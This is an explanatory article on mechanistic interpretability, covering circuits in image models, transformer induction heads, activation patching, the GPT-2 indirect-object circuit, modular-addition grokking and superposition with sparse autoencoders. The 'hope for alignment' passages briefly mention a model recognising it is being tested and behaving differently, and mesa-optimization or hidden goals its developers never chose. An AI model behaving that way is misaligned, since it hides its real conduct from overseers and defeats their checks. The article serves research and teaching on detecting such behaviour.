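# Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering neural networks as an alignment method

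## The idea of reverse-engineering a network, from image models to transformers (2017 to 2022)

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers break a network into components, work out what each one does, and then interfere with the components to check their conclusions. They aim to describe the network's algorithm in a way that a person can follow. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and software agents, and much of it is motivated by AI safety. The field's methods and vocabulary come largely from a small group who studied image classifiers in the late 2010s.

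A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes on the results, called activations. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and a measure of error called the loss, but they don't choose the weights. A training procedure sets those by adjusting them in small steps, in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a modern model has billions of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that pools the views of 29 researchers, that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone who has the weights can print every number, but there are no labels explaining what the numbers do.

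Methods for explaining networks existed before this field had a name. Saliency maps, SHAP and LIME score each part of an input by how much it mattered to one decision. For a photograph that a classifier labels "dog", they might pick out the snout, but they don't show how the network gets from the snout to the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for mechanistic work. The work has to analyze the network's internal parts, and it has to support causal claims by changing those parts and observing what happens. Researchers use the term more loosely than this, as both reviews acknowledge, and work under the same label can support conclusions of very different strength.

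Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps, the same ones an engineer would follow with an unfamiliar engine:

1. Decomposition: break the network into simpler parts.
2. Description: form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. Validation: test the hypothesis, and if it fails, revise the description or the decomposition.

Decomposing a network is harder than it looks because neurons, attention heads and layers are the parts a programmer defined, and nothing in training forces each of them to have a single function.

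### Image models and the Circuits thread

In 2017 Chris Olah and co-workers published work on feature visualization in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. The method starts with an image of random noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise a chosen neuron's activation, makes those changes, and repeats. The result is a picture of what activates the neuron, such as curves for one neuron and dog heads for another. The picture counts as causal evidence because its contents were produced by changes that raised the activation. But it shows what activates the neuron most and can miss a second, rarer trigger, so the group also collected real photographs that activated each neuron.

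Knowing what a neuron responds to does not explain how the network produces that response. Olah began trying to work this out from the weights in 2018, and in March 2020 a team then mostly at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles in *Distill*. Its introductory essay, *Zoom In* (2020) by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, made three claims.

- Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron).
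- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read algorithms off those weights.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

The team called these claims speculative and compared them with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

One of the essay's circuits is a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. In a network of this type, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The car detector is a neuron in the middle layers that takes input from earlier neurons, some of which respond to windows and others to wheels. The window connections excite it at the top of the grid, and the wheel connections excite it at the bottom,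 so it fires when windows sit above wheels, as they do on a car seen from the side. To the team's surprise, the next layer has no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The team named this arrangement superposition, and it made neurons a much less convenient unit of analysis than the car detector suggests.

The best-tested case in the essay was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. The team gave seven kinds of evidence for this interpretation. In the most demanding test, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and got neurons that behaved much like the trained ones. Few later explanations have been tested so strictly. The team had much less evidence for universality. They found the same curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual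 network, but the essay itself calls this evidence anecdotal. The claim is still unsettled. Its best-known test case came from language models, where one behaviour appears in almost every model but is produced by more than one kind of circuit.

### The transformer as a sum

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, and methods built for image networks did not apply to it directly. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the architecture in an equivalent form that is easier to analyze. Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was again a co-author.

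A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and a block called the MLP processes each position separately. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

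The point that Elhage and colleagues built on is that no layer replaces the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it. They called the running total the residual stream:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can take a single attention head's contribution and compute how much it directly raised or lowered the score of any candidate word. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number in the stream, such as the 14th, to mean anything on its own.

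Attention heads divide further. Textbooks describe the heads of a layer as a bundle whose results the network joins and then mixes. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is algebraically the same as letting each head work alone and adding up the results. A head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O, but they act only in two pairs. Writing x(i) for the residual stream at position i:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ QᵀK x(j)

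output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · OV x(j)

The QK part determines which earlier positions the head attends to. It scores each earlier position j against the current position i, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights A that add up to one. The OV part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The two parts are separate, so a researcher can study one while holding the other fixed.

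In a model with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, this is enough to write out the whole computation as tables of tokens. The tables contain patterns such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". The weights also explain a small error in the model. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK part does not depend on which word the OV part promotes. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues conceded that nobody could hold the model in their head. They had also made little progress on MLP blocks, which contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and had left them out of this model.

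A cruder tool uses the same additive structure. The logit lens, introduced by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding to the residual stream before the last layer. In a 40-layer network, one can decode the stream after layer 10 as though the computation had stopped there, then do the same after layer 20 to see how the prediction changes. The tuned lens improves on this by training a small correction for each layer, since early layers may not represent predictions in a form that the unembedding can decode. Both tools show which predictions the model favors at a given depth, but not which components contributed to them, so Elhage and colleagues preferred to work with the separate contributions.

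### Induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written. Elhage and colleagues found their most influential result in these models. After the text "red fox saw red", a good guess for the next word is "fox", because "fox" followed "red" earlier. A head in the first layer and a head in the second work together to produce that guess.

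| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds here | Match with the query "red" from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | fox | "the token before me was red" | yes |
| 3 | saw | "the token before me was fox" | no |
| 4 | red | "the token before me was saw" | no |

The first-layer head, a previous-token head, always attends one step back and copies information about that token into the current position. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 compares its own token, "red", with the information copied into each earlier position. It attends to position 2 because the token before that position was also "red". The OV part then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score of "fox". The same steps complete any sequence "A B … A" with "B", whatever A and B are. The researchers tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where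 knowledge of English could not help, and the heads attended to the right places. One layer cannot do this, because the score a single head gives to "fox" depends only on "fox" and the current "red", not on the token before "fox".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions from the text in its prompt, with no change to the weights. It is usually tested with few-shot learning, where the prompt gives some worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This choice of measure led to a good deal of later disagreement.

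Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (at 0.4, the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times the probability late in the text that it gives early on). Induction heads appeared in the same window. For the largest models, of up to 13 billion parameters, this correlation was the main evidence. In small models, the researchers could intervene. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could compare against the preceding token, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning ability they had lacked. They also deleted heads one at a time and found that in small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They called the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP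 blocks, and ran no deletions on the large models. The paper includes a table grading the evidence for each class of model.

The large claim has not held up for few-shot learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task shown in the examples. The two groups overlap somewhat in behaviour, so deleting one partly damages the other. Once Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. The loss measure used in 2022 captures a different ability, and on that measure removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap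 narrowed with size.

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, and speculated that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of that idea by training a one-billion-parameter model without the incentive to copy. They excluded from the loss every token that could be predicted by copying from an earlier pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of the training text. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% relative to a normal model, and the abrupt transition disappeared. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the model scored 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. When the examples could not contain the answer, it scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed. Some weak induction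 heads also formed, so the experiment does not show that induction heads are dispensable, but its results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 account, in which the rest of in-context learning follows from one transition.

Newer evidence supports the other side, although it bears on the narrower claim. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the training texts that contribute most to induction heads, many of them repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML. When they removed these texts from the training of small models (14 to 160 million parameters), induction heads formed later or more weakly and in-context learning suffered. Duplicating the texts had the opposite effect. The experiment is causal, though confounders are still possible. However, its score is a close variant of the one from 2022, which rewards copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal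 Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, also found that deleting induction heads impairs recall of items in order more than deleting random heads does.

The circuit has survived as an explanation of how transformers continue repeated text, but its description has become more detailed. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in their largest model that also matched words across languages, and suspected that these heads ran a "fuzzy" version of the same algorithm. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) attributes much of this behavior to separate concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words, while the original kind copies tokens verbatim. A proof in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that even the basic two-layer circuit can go beyond strict matching and blend evidence from longer and shorter stretches of matching context. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues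 also saw signs of a second mechanism with different wiring, which finds the earlier "red", retrieves its position and moves one step forward.

### Features as directions

Matching "something similar" only makes sense if similar things have similar vectors. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this assumption. Under this hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction in its activation space, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. The hypothesis extends the first claim of *Zoom In* to language models, and Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses.

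To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the layer's activations and the feature's direction, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the feature "this text is French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). For one sentence the activations are (3, 4, 1), and the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. For another they are (4, −3, 1), and the reading is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The first activation is higher for the second sentence, so someone who looked only at that neuron would pick the wrong sentence as French. A component writes a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Adding (1.2, 1.6, 0), twice the feature's direction, to the second sentence's activations raises the reading from 0 to 2.

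A successful reading shows only that the information is present. Finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which swaps in activations from a different run.

### The hope for alignment

Elhage and colleagues compared their project to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. If it worked, they wrote, it might help to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. Testing a model's behaviour cannot do all of this. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Someone who could read the model's computation could check the reasoning behind a good answer as well as the answer itself.

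The work on induction heads includes an early, modest attempt at such a check. Some safety researchers had worried that in-context learning might come from mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process of its own, possibly towards goals its developers never chose. Olsson and colleagues examined the mechanism and reported that induction heads were the main source of in-context learning in small models, with no sign of an internal optimizer. They could not determine whether the same was true of large models, where the worry mattered most.

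## Tracing algorithms inside small models, and testing the explanations (from 2022)

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied a task closer to ordinary language than the simple one induction heads perform. They asked how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model answers "Mary", the indirect object. In more than 99% of such sentences, it ranks the indirect object above the repeated name. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the remaining name. The team wanted to know whether the model does the same, and which heads it uses.

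### Activation patching

Their main tool was a refinement of activation patching. The basic method runs the model three times. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls these the clean, corrupted and patched runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations.
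2. In the corrupted run, it processes the same sentence with one name changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the one saved from the clean run.

If the third run moves back towards "Mary", that activation carries something that distinguishes the two sentences. The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example from an open-source library that many researchers use for these experiments, reports an average of 3.55 on clean sentences of this kind and −3.55 on corrupted ones. A difference of 3.55 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Researchers then rescale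 the result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If patching one head raised the difference from −3.55 to −1.42, the head's score would be 2.13 / 7.10 = 0.30. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Patching the residual stream one layer and one position at a time shows that the deciding information is at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the last word of the sentence around layers 7 and 8.

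The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both sentences above call for a name, so patching between them cannot reveal the components that detect that a name should come next. Patching in only one direction can also miss part of a mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that needs two inputs at once. Restoring one input in a corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either input in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If the component needs only one of the two inputs, restoring either one in a corrupted run is enough to recover the behaviour, while corrupting just one in a clean run has no effect.

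An ordinary patch also affects everything downstream, so if head A matters, the score is the same whether it writes directly to the output or acts through a later head B. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the changed activation only along a chosen route, such as from A to B, while the other heads still receive A's original output. This let the team work backwards, looking first for heads that write directly to the output, then for heads that influence those, and so on.

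### The circuit for indirect objects

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".)

| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
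| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copied information to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying when researchers disable the name movers |

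Much of this matches the three-step method a person might use. The backup heads were a surprise. When the team disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so removing a component can have little effect even when it is central to the computation.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences that name three different people. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found discrepancies of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the model's normal score than the full 26-head circuit did. The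 explanation also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

Still, the circuit supported a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate with an extra sentence about John was 0.4%. The team admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

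### Addition on a circle

The GPT-2 circuit describes which heads pass on which information, but little of the arithmetic inside them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, got much closer to a full algorithm by studying a much simpler model. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training data contained 30% of all possible pairs, and the model soon memorised them. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

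The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It turns each input a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It uses these to compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c. The value reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

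Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, about 51.4°. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of nine steps and equally of two steps, since seven steps make a full turn. The scores for each candidate are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
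| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out this weakness. Adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at 2 and partly cancel elsewhere.

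The trained network used five frequencies. A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum cut the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Few explanations of a trained network are supported by this much evidence, and the task's known mathematical structure helped.

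The explanation also changed researchers' understanding of grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies present, then with only those five removed. Both losses changed gradually, well before accuracy jumped. The circular algorithm had been forming alongside the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights favour some frequencies over others.

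### One algorithm or several?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks trained on this task find different solutions, contrary to what universality predicts. A transformer with ordinary attention added angles, as described above, which the team named the Clock algorithm. A version that gave every position equal attention used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which "pizza slice" it falls in. This algorithm is weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. Its formula multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are. After the team isolated a single circle in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in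 outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%.

This looked like a clear counterexample to universality on a very simple task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that both networks follow one more general algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the overlap of the groups identifies it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. It found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc in the "Clock" network as in the "Pizza" one, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

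That conclusion seems too strong. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined the final outputs of networks trained with modulus 31. Adding Pizza terms to the Clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza outputs. The other study examined an intermediate layer, so both measurements can be right. Whether two networks have "the same" algorithm then depends on how abstractly one describes it.

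The results for permutations, which are reorderings of a list, are more worrying. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the explanation of modular addition to permutations. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team later trained networks under identical conditions and found a different algorithm in them.

### A board game and a store of facts

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Only the nonlinear probes did this well. Editing the activations until the probe read a different board shifted the model's predictions towards moves that were legal on that board, so the model was using this information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later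 found that a linear probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and that they could change the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to the activations. This supports the view that features are directions, and it means that a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall with causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restores individual activations to see which ones recover the correct answer. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", recovery peaked at early-middle MLP layers, on the last token of the subject, and the team edited facts by changing weights there. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another one instead of adding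 noise, the peak largely faded. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing hardly predicted which layer would be best to edit. An edit can succeed in a layer where the model does not normally store the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, which does not scale. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm, ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, and if the output hardly changes, it permanently deletes the connection. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to name a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already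 found by hand. ACDC takes a lot of compute because every connection needs its own run.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The training software can compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference would change with each activation. The estimate is then:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

Edge attribution patching applies this to connections. The formula assumes that the effect is linear, which is often false, so a later variant (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes in its history of these methods that attribution patching can outperform ACDC despite the approximation.

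### Stricter tests

A circuit can reproduce a model's output even if the researcher's explanation of what its parts do is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, also tests the explanation. For example, if a duplicate token head conveys only the position of the repeated name, its output in one sentence should be interchangeable with its output in any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains.

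Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and co-workers developed, starts with an explicit algorithm and tests whether the network behaves like it under the same interventions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with carrying the one in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If you compute 17 + 25 on paper but use the carry from 30 + 47, you get 32. So if certain activations in a language model represent the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should also make the model answer 32. With a method that learns which directions in the activations to copy, this worked 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so carrying the one is at most a partial account of how the model adds.

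Neither test can show whether a search method finds the right circuit when the right circuit is unknown. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a written program into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known in advance. These weights look unlike those that training produces, so InterpBench trains models to follow a chosen circuit while keeping their weights more realistic.

Patching can also mislead when researchers apply it to a direction within an activation, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023. In a simple example, an activation has two numbers. The first differs between prompts, but no later component uses it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Copying the whole clean activation into the corrupted run does not affect the output. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction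 (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the output. The patch has activated a pathway that was idle in both runs, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction carries the information. They suggested that the same effect may explain why edits to facts succeed in unexpected layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. Makelov and colleagues had given an example where the technique works, and had not called for abandoning it. Whichever side is right, comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is a quick check.

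The doubt about whether an explanation is unique is harder to answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many different circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction. They discuss one answer, which is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, since two explanations that fit the same tests could disagree about that.

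### Circuit finding in 2025 and 2026

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) let researchers compare search methods on common tasks. It measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 as a perfect score. EAP-IG did best overall. Its circuits scored 0.03 for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where random circuits scored 0.75, and 0.22 for hard school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where random circuits scored 0.74.

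The benchmark also includes a model whose circuit is known. Exact patching of each connection, which the faster methods approximate, had the best score of all on GPT-2's indirect-object task, but in the known-circuit model it ranked the true connections worse than chance. It scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.81 for the best method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses how they work together.

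Later work has mostly improved the tools. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked well in a competition based on the benchmark. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats EAP-IG as the leading intervention-based method. The range of tasks has grown more slowly. *CircuitKIT* (2026) attributes this to the labour of writing matched clean and corrupted prompts, which has largely confined the field to a few standard examples.

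OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the model rather than the method of searching for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections to trace. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

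One circuit determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP block has one neuron that detects any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the current position. The complete circuit diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging the number of open brackets over the text. The team predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. It did, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

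Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. The team has begun to train sparse models as translations of existing dense ones. In an early test, flipping the quote signal in the sparse model and making the corresponding change in the dense model made the dense model far more likely to output the other quotation mark. The team's circuits have passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, though the team thinks full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

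## What the basic units are: superposition, sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons (2022 to 2026)

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads. MLP blocks are harder to analyze because many of their neurons seem to have no single function. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, a researcher who sees that one is active learns little about what the network is processing.

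The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that researchers observe polysemanticity, and that superposition is one explanation for it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction involving many neurons, and these directions overlap. Each neuron then contributes to many features and appears to respond to unrelated things.

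### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a very small network does this. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is usually zero. The network compresses them into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of offsets that the network learns. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

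L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If a network has two dimensions for five features that are often active, it keeps only the two most important features and puts them at right angles to each other. If the features are rarely active, it keeps all five and arranges their directions like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two steps apart.

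The table shows what the network recovers if every offset is −0.31.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 active, overlaps | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After offset and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 active, overlaps | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After offset and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

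When only feature 1 is active, the offset cancels the small positive overlaps and ReLU removes the negative ones. Only feature 1 remains, and slightly longer directions would bring its value back up to 1. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network loses both and recovers feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. Two or more coincide on about 2% of inputs if each is active on 5% of them, and on 81% if each is active on half. Without the ReLU, nothing filters out the interference, and the network keeps only two features, however rare the features are.

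Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and has to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different right answer. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model is certain there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training will favour the polysemantic neuron.

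### Sparse autoencoders

Supposing that features do overlap, researchers need a way to recover their directions from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The numbers fᵢ give the strength of each feature, the vectors dᵢ are the feature directions, and b_d and bₑ are offsets. The SAE's training loss has two parts:

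loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second penalty, the problem would have no unique answer, because there are more unknown feature strengths than activations to infer them from.

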